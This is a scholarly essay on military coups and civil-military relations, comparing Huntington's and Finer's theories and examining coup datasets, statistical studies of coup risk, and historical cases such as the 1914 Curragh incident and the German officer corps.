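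The two books are easier to reconcile if we remember that they are about different kinds of states. The earlier one is mainly about states like the United States, where institutions were strong enough that the remaining question was how generals and politicians should divide the work. The later one is about states with weak institutions. Together they imply that a government with weak parties can't protect itself just by sending its officers on better courses. Stepan's work is harder to reconcile with Huntington's argument, because it suggests that some courses make matters worse, which would make the military itself part of the explanation.

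Huntington cited Chile, Uruguay and Mexico as Latin American countries whose armies stayed out of politics. They were the only countries in the region without a coup in the two decades after the Second World War. He also used Chile to illustrate a *civic* society, one whose institutions are strong for its level of participation. Five years after his book appeared, soldiers ended civilian rule in both Chile and Uruguay. Huntington could answer that participation had outgrown Chile's institutions, since the number of Chileans voting roughly tripled between 1958 and 1973. That is a fair reply, but it means that a civic society can become vulnerable to a coup within a few years, so an observer has to keep checking the balance between participation and institutions.

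The Soviet Union raises a different difficulty, because its ruling party looked very strong by Huntington's criteria but still collapsed. Francis Fukuyama, who wrote the foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book, calls Soviet political development a Potemkin village because even many of the party's leaders did not believe in the system. The coup of 1991 failed, so the case counts more against Huntington's measure of strength than against his theory of coups.

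Alan Wells, in *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice*, tested the claim that military factors do not explain coups. He studied 31 African states in the 1960s. Features of the armed forces, such as their size and budget, together with American aid, accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in coup activity. Social and economic conditions accounted for about 16 per cent, and all the variables together for 56 per cent. These figures are weak evidence for military explanations, because Wells used about fifteen variables on 31 countries, and that many random variables would be expected to account for nearly half the variation. He also had no measure of parties or other political institutions, so his results are little evidence for or against Huntington's theory.

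Measuring those institutions is the hardest problem. If age counts as strength, a regime scores well because it has avoided coups, and the count restarts at zero after each one. Tannahill and Deegan's study of South America used the age of the regime, the age of the governing party, and a score from 0 to 6 for whether the party had its own organisation and could act independently of its leader. Under civilian governments, the army intervened less where the party was older (a correlation of −0.24) and where it scored higher (−0.31). Under military governments, older regimes went with more military involvement (0.49), which shows that age measures how long the rulers have lasted, whether they are civilians or soldiers.

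The party score is the better measure because it doesn't count years, although the people who assign it usually know how the country's history turned out. The same study found no strong link between social mobilisation and intervention, which seems to contradict the first step in Huntington's causal chain. He could reply that mobilisation only does harm where institutions lag behind it, so a fair test would have to measure the gap between mobilisation and institutions.

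## What the statistics on coups add

Most of the evidence so far comes from single countries or small groups of them. Worldwide counts of coups show how often soldiers try to seize power and in what kinds of country, so they are a useful check on a close study of one army. But they leave out some of what Finer meant by military intervention, and researchers disagree about which events to count.

### Deciding what to count

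Powell and Thyne count open and illegal attempts by soldiers, or by other members of the state's elite, to remove the chief executive. They therefore leave out legal pressure, such as General Anupong's blunt advice to Thailand's prime minister to resign in 2008. They also leave out the army pressure that made Argentine President Frondizi's cabinet resign in 1959, because Frondizi himself stayed in office. They don't count a ruler's seizure of extra powers or a foreign invasion, such as Tanzania's, which drove out Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979. They do count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA helped.

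These rules exclude most of what Finer called influence and blackmail, so an army could get its way for decades by threatening ministers and never appear in the data.

Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours. Newspapers often miss them, and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Excluding them is sensible, but the data then can't show how many plotters gave up before they acted.

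Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier ones and checking 1,259 alleged coups one by one. They rejected about 810. In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened, in 167 nobody had openly moved against the executive, and 153 were rebel fighting. Their final list had 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

The Cline Center's data set covers more kinds of event than Powell and Thyne's, including conspiracies and coups that rebels started. Even without the conspiracies, it has 880 events, almost 400 more than researchers using Powell and Thyne's data usually report. It starts five years earlier, but that can't explain such a large gap, so most of the difference must come from broader rules for what to include or wider sources.

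| Source | Years | Attempts, including successes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original list | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 |
| Their release of September 2015 | 1950–2015 | 474 | – |
| Their data as used in a study of navies | 1950–2016 | 475 | – |
| Their data as used in a working paper on regimes | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 |

The figure for 2015 comes from the file notes in *Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)*. The next two come from *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, by Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, and from the working paper *coups and regimes*.

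The original count of 457 seems to have held up, since each later total is only slightly higher, as we would expect if the compilers had mostly added new attempts. But the totals would look the same if they had also added some old events and deleted about as many. Powell and Thyne announced on 29 August 2026 that "substantial revisions" were coming within weeks, so the count may soon change.

The other lists change too. One Cline Center release added 94 events. The center withdrew another because it had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy. Judging by its code number, that event was probably Guinea-Bissau's coup of 26 November 2025. The coup is also hard to classify. According to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026), the opposition suspected the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of arranging it himself to avoid losing an election, which he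 denied. If the opposition was right, Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude the coup, because nobody was trying to unseat him.

The attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 raises a similar question. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace and the presidential guard pushed them back. State television went off the air for about an hour. According to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), the soldiers' demands were unknown and the Russian ambassador spoke of a mutiny. Because the soldiers attacked the palace, an attempted coup is the better guess, but if they only wanted better supplies, the event does not belong on the list.

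Agreement between coup lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers use one another's lists. In 2011 the Center for Systemic Peace compared its list with Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. Powell and Thyne had used an earlier version of the Center's list.

### Decline, and eleven African coups

Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Soldiers carried out 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 more in 1966. From 1950 to 2010 there were about 7.5 attempts a year on average, but in the last ten of those years there were about 3.5. The totals in the table imply 34 further attempts between 2011 and 2023, or 2.6 a year. The number of states has more than doubled since Finer counted 79, so the risk to a typical country has fallen even more steeply.

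The original list has 169 attempts in Africa, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East, 59 in Asia and 12 in Europe. The recent rise is mostly in Africa, where Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups between 2020 and 2025. Mali and Burkina Faso had two each, and Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau had one each.

They put the African total since 1950 at "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups", which makes sense only if the 112 are failures. That gives 223 attempts, close to the 226 in Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. The 54 attempts above the original 169 can't all have happened after 2010, because the whole world had only about 34 between then and 2023. The compilers probably defined the regions differently, perhaps by putting some North African countries in the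 Middle East.

Soldiers who seize power have also become slower to give it up. Yekple and Mitkov report that from 2002 to 2020 the median coup leader handed over power after 22 days. None of the coups since 2020 has restored civilian rule. In Chad and Gabon the coup leaders held elections that kept them in office.

### Poverty, past coups and weak regimes

John Londregan and Keith Poole, in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), studied coups in 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Coups were about 21 times as frequent in the poorest countries as in the richest. Even after they allowed for income, a country that had just had a coup was more likely to have another, a pattern they called the *coup trap*.

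Londregan and Poole found little sign that coups worsen the trap by making countries poorer. Eurasia Review's *Coup Leaders’ Promises Fall Short* cites later research by Giovanni Carbone and Alessandro Pellegata, who found that growth in sub-Saharan Africa fell from nearly 4 per cent a year before a coup to barely 1 per cent afterwards. This comparison can't show how these countries would have grown without a coup, but it suggests that coups there have not usually followed a slump.

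Londregan and Poole also relied on an older list by Charles Taylor and David Jodice, which includes seizures of power by groups outside the state. Powell and Thyne checked 584 events from that list and rejected 276. Many of the rejected events were plots or rebel fighting that never changed a government, so they matter less to a study of successful seizures.

Later tests have mostly supported the main result. In 2016 Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt tested 66 factors that other researchers had proposed to explain coups. They ran about three million regressions, each with a different combination of factors, to see which ones remained linked to coups when the other variables changed. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence did so most consistently.

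It is less clear why earlier coups predict later ones. A coup may teach officers how easy it is to take power, as Finer's cases suggest, or give the losers a reason to strike back. But some lasting weakness that nobody has measured may instead cause both the earlier coup and the later one. Two of the eleven recent African coups followed another coup since 2020 in the same country, after nine months in Mali and eight in Burkina Faso. Both cases fit either explanation.

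*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003), by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, separates a state's lasting weaknesses from the events that trigger a coup. A lost war or a riot may set off a coup in a fragile state but not in a stable one. Belkin and Schofer measured fragility by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and the record of past coups. The first two are close to what Finer meant by political culture. Including past coups makes the measure partly circular, like Finer's grades.

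Coup attempts are also more common under some types of regime than others. According to *coups and regimes*, military regimes make up 5.6 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year) but had over 22 per cent of coup attempts, about four times their share. Regimes built around one leader had 13 per cent of the country-years and 23 per cent of the attempts. Dominant-party regimes had 22.6 per cent of the country-years but only 16.7 per cent of the attempts, which fits Huntington's view that strong parties keep soldiers out of politics. Military regimes usually begin with a coup, however, so part of their high rate may reflect the coup trap, in which one coup makes another more likely.

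### What armies spend, drive and sail

Huntington had written that military explanations do not explain military interventions. Several later studies suggest that he overstated this.

In a 2012 study, Jonathan Powell analysed coup attempts and their outcomes together, because plotters who expect to fail usually don't try. Larger armies and larger military budgets were each associated with fewer attempts. Powell interprets an army's size as a sign of how hard a coup is to coordinate, since plotters in a large army have more people to win over and more who could stop them.

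Tannahill and Deegan had found the reverse for spending in South America, where bigger budgets went with more military involvement in politics. Both results may be right, because Tannahill and Deegan's scale included influence and pressure, while Powell counted attempts to remove a government, and an army that can get money by making threats has less need of a coup.

*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared armies by their number of armoured vehicles per soldier between 1979 and 2019. Armies with more vehicles per soldier attempted fewer coups, although people usually picture a coup with tanks in the capital. One explanation is that new equipment keeps officers content and busy. Choulis and colleagues prefer the explanation that heavy weapons make a failed coup much bloodier. If two armoured units end up on opposite sides, the fighting will destroy both,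 so officers hesitate to start a coup. This agrees with Singh's view that officers try above all to avoid fighting one another.

Rich countries can afford more tanks and have fewer coups anyway, so the result depends on how well the study separates the effect of wealth from that of equipment. Earlier research also found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, so a ruler who buys tanks may reduce the risk of a coup but make an insurgency harder to defeat.

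Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago studied navies in all states from 1970 to 2007 and found that countries with a larger navy relative to their army had more coup attempts. They argue that navies recruit from the urban middle class and have bases near cities, so naval officers pick up that class's discontent and have civilian allies when they act. Their leading example is Chile in 1973. The Argentine navy that turned on Perón drew its officers from the elite, so the link there must have worked through a different class. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago acknowledge that their models show associations and not causes.

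### Unrest, insurgency and the odds of success

Johnson and Thyne (2018) found that protests made coups more likely, especially peaceful protests near the capital. But Gläßel and colleagues found that only strikes raised the risk for governments fighting insurgents. Their sample was narrower, and officers may learn less about public opinion from demonstrations during a war.

Insurgency can give soldiers a justification for a coup and then threaten their own hold on power, as in Niger. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes that General Tchiani justified his 2023 coup by the previous government's failure against jihadists, but the violence then got worse and reached the capital. The junior officers and frontline troops who bore the losses had little say in how Tchiani fought the war. In 2025 soldiers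 at Termit mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. This is one expert's reading of one country, and Singh found no link between insurgent activity and the cluster of coups he studied. But Singh asked whether a recent rise in attacks set off those coups, while Ben Hammou describes years of attrition.

Researchers know less about what makes an attempt succeed. Success rates are close to half in every type of regime, according to *coups and regimes*. The working paper explains this with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the benefit of winning and *C* the cost of failing. A coup is worth trying if

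*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *B* and *C* are about equal, *p* has to be above one half. The actual success rate of 49.9 per cent only weakly supports this. If plotters judged their chances correctly and acted only when *p* was above one half, clearly more than half of attempts should succeed. Either plotters are too optimistic, or many accept worse odds because doing nothing is also dangerous. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in 1971 when President Obote was trying to remove him from his command.

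### Why coups became rarer

Choulis and colleagues report two common explanations for the decline. One is that foreign governments and regional organisations became more hostile to coups. The other is that more autocracies began to hold multiparty elections, which give ambitious people another way to compete for office. Rising incomes and heavier armies are other possible explanations.

The dates only partly fit the idea that foreign hostility reduced coups. Attempts had been falling since the 1960s, when both superpowers were willing to back coups, and rose to a small peak just as the Cold War ended. Recent events fit better. Niger's junta broke with France and turned to Russia, and Russian troops helped to retake the air base in August 2026. A junta with such a patron has less to fear from sanctions. This plausibly explains the rise since 2020, but it is hard to test with so few countries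 involved.

Elections seem to help only while people believe that voting can remove a leader. In Guinea, President Condé reset his term limits by referendum and won a third term in 2020, and soldiers overthrew him the next year. Yekple and Mitkov describe surveys in 39 African countries in which 66 per cent of people rejected military rule, but 54 per cent would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. These people may value the institutions but no longer trust the politicians running them. That might be a fairer description than "a low political culture", which Finer would probably have used. The surveys help to explain why crowds welcome coups, but they don't show that public support causes them, which Singh doubts.

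Income and mechanisation change slowly. Either could have contributed to a decline over fifty years, but neither can explain a sudden rise after 2020.

### What the numbers leave unmeasured

The studies are most informative about institutions and opportunity. Poverty, weak civil society and regimes without a strong party are all associated with more coups, broadly as Finer and Huntington expected. Strikes, protests and slow growth are reasonable measures of opportunity, although a strike may also anger officers and so affect their disposition to intervene.

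Statistics on coups mostly lack information on officers' disposition. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced a new data set in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* because no earlier worldwide data set had useful information on who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. Even that information exists only for officers who acted. Military budgets and equipment are poor substitutes for data on disposition, because they can make officers more content but also stronger.

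Professionalism is even harder to measure. Huntington meant expertise, responsibility to the state and corporate unity, and a researcher can count military academies but not the sense of responsibility they instil. Brazil's war college would raise the country's score on any such count, although Stepan thought it had made officers more political. Choulis and colleagues suggest that their result might arise because training on complex weapons makes soldiers more professional, but they did not measure this. So we learn very little about Huntington's theory from a regression that finds no role for professionalism or leaves it out.

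### From yearly rates to a ten-year forecast

The statistics are most useful as a starting point for a forecast. If the chance of an attempt in any one year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without an attempt is (1 − *p*)^10. The chance of at least one attempt in those ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

*Coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts worldwide in about 12,000 country-years. It counts 17 in Sudan between 1955 and 2023 and none in South Africa since 1950.

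| | Attempts and years | Yearly rate | Chance of an attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 17 in 69 | 24.6% | 94% |
| World average | 491 in about 12,000 | 4.1% | 34% |
| South Africa, adjusted | (0 + 1) in (74 + 2) | 1.3% | 12% |

Six of Sudan's coup attempts succeeded. Counting only those, the yearly rate is 8.7 per cent and the chance of a successful coup within ten years is 60 per cent.

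South Africa's raw rate is zero, so without an adjustment the formula would always give a zero chance of a coup. A standard correction adds one imaginary attempt and two imaginary years. The result is rough, because 74 years without an attempt can't rule out a true rate of 4 per cent a year. A country with that rate would still have about one chance in twenty of such a record. It is better to use the rate for similar countries. Europe had 12 attempts from 1950 to 2010, which, assuming about 30 states, gives a yearly rate of 0.7 per cent and a ten-year chance of about 6 per cent.

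The Sudanese figure is probably too high. Sudan had two attempts in the autumn of 2021, and dividing attempts by years treats them as falling in separate years. If the 17 attempts fell in only 14 different years, the ten-year chance would be 90 per cent.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because the coup trap makes bad years cluster. Suppose a country spends half its decades at a yearly risk of 40 per cent and half at 10 per cent. Its average yearly risk is 25 per cent, which gives a 94 per cent chance over ten years. But the true chance is 65 per cent in a calm decade and over 99 per cent in a bad one, so an observer who knows which kind of decade the country is in can estimate the risk much more accurately than by using the average.

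Bolivia shows how far a base rate can mislead. It had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, about two every three years. At the end of 1984, the formula would have given it a more than 99.9 per cent chance of another attempt within ten years. Bolivia then went 39 years without one in Powell and Thyne's data, until soldiers broke into the old presidential palace in La Paz in June 2024.

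## Control by professional autonomy: Huntington

In *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington advises governments to lower the risk of a coup by making officers as professional as possible and leaving military matters to them. In return, he expects officers to obey.

This was controversial in 1957. As the political scientist Risa Brooks recounts in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), critics disliked Huntington's praise of the Prussian army, and some thought he was glorifying militarism. He had also sided with General Emory Upton in an old American quarrel. Upton had admired the Prussian system and wanted career officers to have authority over military operations. On the other side, General John Palmer wanted an army of citizen-soldiers with close ties to society, and warned during the Second World War that giving career officers a monopoly of command would break with George Washington's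 tradition.

### What makes an officer a professional

Huntington compares officers with doctors and lawyers, and looks for three things that such professions have in common.

*Expertise* is the skill that only members of the profession have. For officers it is "the management of violence", which means planning and directing the work of large armed organisations. Huntington thinks firing a gun is a craft, so he leaves ordinary soldiers out of the profession. He also leaves out army doctors, whose expertise is medicine.

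*Responsibility* is the duty to use this skill for the client's benefit. An officer's client is the state, so he may not sell his skill to the highest bidder or use it for his own advantage.

*Corporateness* is the officers' sense of being a distinct body, with its own training, ranks and standards, which decides who may join.

By this definition, the profession is young. Finer, summarising Huntington, writes that before the French Revolution officers were either mercenaries who followed their paymaster or noblemen who followed their king, even into exile. Huntington dates the profession's beginning to 6 August 1808, when Prussia, recently defeated by Napoleon, opened officers' commissions to men of education and courage, whatever their birth. By 1900 few European armies lacked a professional officer corps.

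### Two pressures and the military mind

Huntington thinks two forces shape every army (p. 2). The *functional imperative* is the need to meet threats to the country's security. The *societal imperative* comes from the ideas, social forces and institutions that dominate the country. An army that reflects only its society's values may be unable to fight, while one built only for war may be impossible for its society to live with.

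Huntington deduces what officers will believe from the job they do (pp. 61–79). They must prepare for attack, so they assume that people are prone to conflict. An army fights as a group, so they put the group before the individual. Orders must travel quickly down the ranks, so they treat obedience as the highest virtue. He calls this *military mind* both militaristic and pacifist. The officer always wants larger and readier forces, but he rarely wants a war, because he never feels ready enough.

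Huntington describes this outlook as conservative. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, warns that the word has little to do with today's American conservatives. Here it means pessimism about human nature and respect for authority. Huntington thought most American civilians were liberals, who believed people could improve, put individual rights first and liked to question authority.

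Huntington deduced the military mind, so it may not match real officers. Atkinson cites survey research by Darrell Driver suggesting that American officers don't hold the conservative beliefs Huntington ascribed to them. He adds that Huntington would surely reply that an army needs these values whether or not its officers have them. That reply defends the deduction, but it makes the military mind a standard for officers rather than a description of them.

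### The bargain

Civilians can reduce the army's political power in two ways (pp. 80–85). Under *subjective control*, one civilian group gains power over the army and makes it share the group's outlook. The group may be a social class, a branch of government or, as in the Soviet Union, a ruling party. Huntington noticed that groups lacking this power have often used "civilian control" as a slogan. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England, Parliament demanded civilian control to take the army away from the Crown, even though the Crown was also civilian.

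Under *objective control*, civilians give up trying to make soldiers resemble themselves. Huntington says this works by "militarizing the military". His reasoning has four steps:

1. Civilians give officers autonomy in military matters.
2. Officers who run their own profession develop high standards and spend their careers trying to meet them.
3. The work absorbs them, so they come to see politics as somebody else's job and become politically neutral.
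4. They then carry out the wishes of any civilian group that gains legitimate authority.

Owens (2007), in *Democracy at Arms*, explains that officers' autonomy extends only to how they conduct operations and tactics, while civilians decide policy and grand strategy.

Huntington believes objective control also produces the strongest army. Under subjective control, a government makes its army more obedient in ways that weaken it, for instance by promoting generals for their loyalty to a party. Under objective control, the same habits keep officers out of politics and make them good at war, so a country would not have to choose between a strong army and an obedient one.

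According to Huntington, whether a country can get this bargain depends on its ideology. He describes five patterns of civil-military relations (pp. 96–97), in which "antimilitary" means hostile to the officers' professional outlook.

| Society's ideology | Army's political power | Officers' professionalism | Huntington's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimilitary | High | Low | Countries in the Middle East, Asia and Latin America where the profession developed late |
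| Antimilitary | Low | Low | Totalitarian states, especially Germany in the Second World War |
| Antimilitary | Low | High | The United States from the Civil War to the Second World War |
| Pro-military | High | High | Prussia and Germany under Bismarck and Moltke |
| Pro-military | Low | High | Britain in the twentieth century, to some extent |

Nazi Germany is among the antimilitary societies even though Owens lists fascism among the ideologies Huntington called pro-military. The Nazis admired soldiers but did not share the officers' way of thinking, because they glorified war, whereas Huntington's professional officer regards it as a danger to prepare for.

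Society's attitude to the military, officers' political power and their professionalism can each take two values, which makes eight possible patterns. Huntington leaves out three of these patterns because he thinks power and professionalism are linked. In an antimilitary society, officers can gain political power only by adopting civilian values, and they lose their professionalism by doing so. In a pro-military society they don't face this choice, so he expects them to be highly professional whether they have much power or little.

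### The forecast for the Cold War

This reasoning made Huntington pessimistic about the United States. He called its old habit of keeping only a tiny army between wars *extirpation*. When a threat forced the country to build a large army, Americans made that army more liberal and less military, which he called *transmutation*. Transmutation could work for a few years, as it had in the world wars, but he thought it would fail in a conflict that might last for decades.

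The Cold War ruled out extirpation, the near-elimination of the military, but a large army would have political power, and officers in a liberal society would lose their professionalism by gaining power. Huntington concluded that the United States could be secure only if the external threat or liberalism weakened. He called liberalism the gravest domestic threat to American military security, and in his last sentence he hoped that nations might find "redemption and security" by making the military standard their own. Atkinson points out that this is a strange conclusion for someone who began by offering a way for officers to serve any legitimate government, whatever its values.

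Feaver compared the forecast with what happened in *Armed Servants* (2003), and Owens summarises his results. The United States kept up large forces for four decades and outlasted the Soviet Union without giving up liberalism. American society almost certainly became more individualistic and more suspicious of the state than it was in 1957.

Huntington was wrong to claim that a liberal country would not sustain the necessary forces at all. Nobody knows how good the American army would have been, though, because the two armies never fought each other, and it did badly in Vietnam.

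The Cold War is also evidence against Huntington's prescription of objective control. According to Feaver, during that period American civilians habitually intruded in military matters, officers became more political, and the armed forces became more like civilian organisations. Huntington's theory implies that this should have made the armed forces weaker and less reliable, but the United States won the Cold War and never came close to a coup. Objective control therefore can't be necessary for either security or obedience, though it might still help.

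Some of Huntington's history is also doubtful. He thought American officers became professional after the Civil War because they lived at remote posts, isolated from civilian life. In 1980 the historian John Gates checked this against the army's reports for 1867 to 1897 and found that between 17 and 44 per cent of the officers on duty were serving in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled part of the country. Many of the rest were in or near cities such as Chicago and San Francisco. They mixed with prominent civilians and, Gates argued, had more in common with the ruling elite than with any other group. If these officers became professional without being isolated, separation from society matters less than Huntington supposed.

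### Finer's objection

Finer agreed that officers absorbed in their work ought to have less interest in politics. But many highly professional officer corps had intervened, most notoriously those of Germany and Japan. He thought Huntington could account for them only by saying that they were not fully professional (pp. 24–25). Owens, who admires much of the theory, similarly describes Huntington as holding that a military that does not obey is not professional.

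Suppose ten countries have well-trained officer corps, and two of them rebel. If we stop counting those two as professional, every professional army obeys, but that would also be true if seven had rebelled. To test the theory, an observer has to measure professionalism separately from obedience, perhaps by entrance examinations, staff colleges and promotion on merit. By that measure, eight of the ten professional armies obeyed, which might be a useful tendency but does not guarantee obedience.

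Huntington included responsibility to the state in his definition of professionalism from the start, so he could fairly reply that he did not add obedience later to save the theory. But this makes the claim that professional officers obey true largely by definition. Whether autonomy produces such officers still needs to be tested.

Huntington's argument for obedience also has a gap. An army can't function unless each rank obeys the one above it (p. 73), which explains why a colonel obeys a general but not why the highest general obeys a minister. Huntington fills the gap with an idea from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, that war is an instrument of policy, so the soldier must serve the politician who makes policy. But a general can accept this and still believe that a particular politician is betraying the state.

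Finer goes further and argues that professionalism itself can push officers into politics, in three ways (pp. 25–28).

Some officers see themselves as serving the state instead of the government in power, as Seeckt and MacArthur did. General Groener said the German army's only goal was to save the state, "far from all party politics". This sounds like the neutrality Huntington wanted, but it carries the danger Finer saw in MacArthur's view.

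Officers may also think that they alone are competent to judge military questions, an attitude Finer calls *military syndicalism*. They start with the size, recruitment and equipment of the forces, on which they often disagree with the government. Then they take an interest in the economy and society, which they see as a reserve of men and materials for war. They may even claim a say in foreign policy by telling the government in which international situations they can guarantee victory. Finer finds this attitude in the German and Japanese armies before the Second World War and in the French army at the time of the Dreyfus affair. Huntington reasons that officers lose interest in policies that do not affect their work, but few important policies have no effect on an army's work.

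The last way is through soldiers' dislike of being used against their own people. They have trained to fight foreigners, and they tend to blame the politicians who order them to act as policemen. Finer thinks this was an important reason for General Gürsel's coup in Turkey in 1960, after the government had repeatedly used troops in political clashes. The rebels sang an old soldiers' ballad with the line "Shall brother strike brother?" This reluctance can also protect the public, since a government needs willing soldiers to crush a peaceful opposition.

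Finer concludes that soldiers will stay out of politics only if they also believe in *civil supremacy*, the principle that elected or otherwise responsible civilians decide the government's major policies and that soldiers must ultimately obey them. He argues that this belief is separate from professionalism, so a highly professional army can lack it.

Huntington's evidence for the belief is uneven. He quotes General Omar Bradley, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and President Kennedy, but a general risks little by making a public statement, and Kennedy was a civilian. A better example is Marshal MacMahon, who was president of France in 1873 when the Count of Chambord, who claimed the throne, came secretly to Versailles to seek his support. MacMahon sympathised with the monarchists, but he refused. Chambord complained that he had expected a Constable of France (the old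 title of the king's chief commander) and had found a colonel of gendarmes.

Finer's theory could become circular in the same way as Huntington's if we inferred officers' belief in civil supremacy from the obedience it is supposed to explain. But that belief is easier to check separately. An observer can look at the oaths officers swear and what staff colleges teach, ask officers whether a general may insist on his advice, and see what they do when they lose an argument with a minister.

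### The Curragh, 1914

Finer's main British test case is the cavalry officers' protest at the Curragh (pp. 26–30). In March 1914 the Liberal government was about to give Ireland Home Rule, and Protestants in Ulster were arming to resist it. The cabinet and the War Office knew that many officers would be very reluctant to fight them. The commander in Ireland, General Sir Arthur Paget, offered these officers an ambiguous chance to resign. Brigadier Hubert Gough and most of his cavalry officers took it.

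According to Gough, Paget told his officers that the order came directly from the Sovereign and asked whether they thought he would obey "those dirty swine of politicians". He was using their loyalty to the Crown to get them to carry out the cabinet's policy. This could work as long as the King acted on his ministers' advice, but it would have been dangerous if the King had openly taken Ulster's side.

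General Fergusson, who commanded an infantry division, persuaded his doubtful officers to stay. He told them that a soldier's first duty was to obey the King and constituted authority, and that officers who refused these orders could not expect their men to obey when sent to deal with a strike. Finer uses this speech to illustrate civil supremacy, but half of it is about discipline, a professional concern, so Huntington could also cite it in support of his own view.

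When the War Office questioned Gough, he said that officers had no right to choose when they would support the civil power, and that he would have gone to Belfast without objecting if Paget had ordered him to. Finer concludes that Gough never disobeyed, since he had only accepted an offer. But Gough was defending his conduct to his superiors, so he had good reason to say he would have obeyed.

The officers also largely won, if we judge control by who gets their way, as Desch does. The war minister, J. E. B. Seely, gave Gough a written assurance that the government would not use the army to crush political opposition to Home Rule. The cabinet disowned the assurance, and Seely and two senior generals resigned, but the government could hardly count on the army to coerce Ulster after that.

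The principle of civil supremacy prevented open defiance, which is important, but officers could still make the consequences of an order so serious that the government would avoid giving it. A minister who wants to know whether an army accepts civil supremacy should therefore also ask which orders he has stopped considering because he fears the officers' response.

### The German officers

Huntington thought no other officer corps had reached such high professional standards as Germany's, which makes it the hardest test of his theory.

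Before 1914 the German officer corps had a great deal of autonomy. It owed allegiance to the Kaiser. The Social Democrats held that the army answered to the elected Reichstag through the war minister, while the right-wing parties and the army itself said that it answered only to the Kaiser. The general staff's plan for a war on two fronts meant marching through neutral Belgium, which was likely to bring Britain into the war. The generals treated this as a technical matter, although it was one of the most important political decisions the country could face.

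Huntington explains the power that Hindenburg and Ludendorff gained during the First World War by saying that they had abandoned professional standards. But they came from the officer corps he admired most, which had been autonomous for decades, so their case is the best evidence against his claim that autonomy keeps officers neutral. A defender of Huntington could blame the civilians, since the Kaiser was supposed to keep soldiers and ministers in their places and failed. Huntington himself argued something similar in 1968, when he treated a professional army mainly as a result of strong institutions.

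The Nazi period is easier for Huntington to explain. Hitler took over command of the armed forces, interfered in operations and promoted generals who shared his views. Civilians had broken their side of the bargain, and we can observe that without knowing whether the generals obeyed. Finer adds that professional feeling had helped Hitler at the start. The generals distrusted the SS, the Nazi party's own armed force, as a rival, but Hitler and Himmler persuaded them not to oppose it by playing on their reluctance to do police work.

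Huntington is less convincing when he judges the generals themselves, in passages that Atkinson examines in detail. Huntington says that some officers became Nazis and share the regime's guilt, while others resisted Hitler, usually from the highest humanitarian and Christian motives. But he also says that the resisters forgot that soldiers don't decide questions of war and peace (p. 77). Most officers only wanted to do their professional duty, which he thinks had become contradictory because they had to obey the state's leaders and also protect the state from the disaster those leaders were causing (pp. 121–122).

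Huntington argues that professional standards justify refusing a politician's absurd order on a purely military question, such as whether a battalion in combat should retreat. He also allows disobedience to illegal and immoral orders, though he expects soldiers to put conscience above obedience only in extreme cases.

Atkinson tests these rules on an order from March 1945, when Hitler told his forces to destroy Germany's own infrastructure. The order was militarily pointless but had a political purpose, so Atkinson argues that Huntington's main rule would require officers to carry it out. Huntington could appeal to his exception for extreme cases, but the general rule would then give officers no guidance when they need it most.

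Atkinson proposes that officers treat society, rather than the regime, as their client. He also thinks that officers, like other professionals, owe a duty to outsiders and must not let clients use their skills to harm those outsiders. This would let us praise the resisters as good professionals. But it also lets officers decide when a government has turned against society, and the plotters in Spain and Argentina were sure that their governments had done so.

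Finer's principle of civil supremacy has a drawback here too. Hitler was legally appointed, so an army that believed in it wholeheartedly would have served him at least as well as the German army did.

### Should politicians keep out of military matters?

Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of strategy, attacked the other half of the bargain in *Supreme Command* (2002). He calls Huntington's division of labour the "normal theory" of civil-military relations, under which civilians set the goals in wartime and then let the soldiers run the war. Cohen studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and argued that they succeeded without following it. In Owens's summary, leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill routinely interfered in operations and even tactics.

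War aims and military methods affect each other. The enemy reacts, so a plan that made sense in the first month may not serve the government's purpose in the tenth. A minor operation can bring a new country into the war or exhaust the public's patience. If politicians step back after setting the goals, they won't know enough about what is happening to change them.

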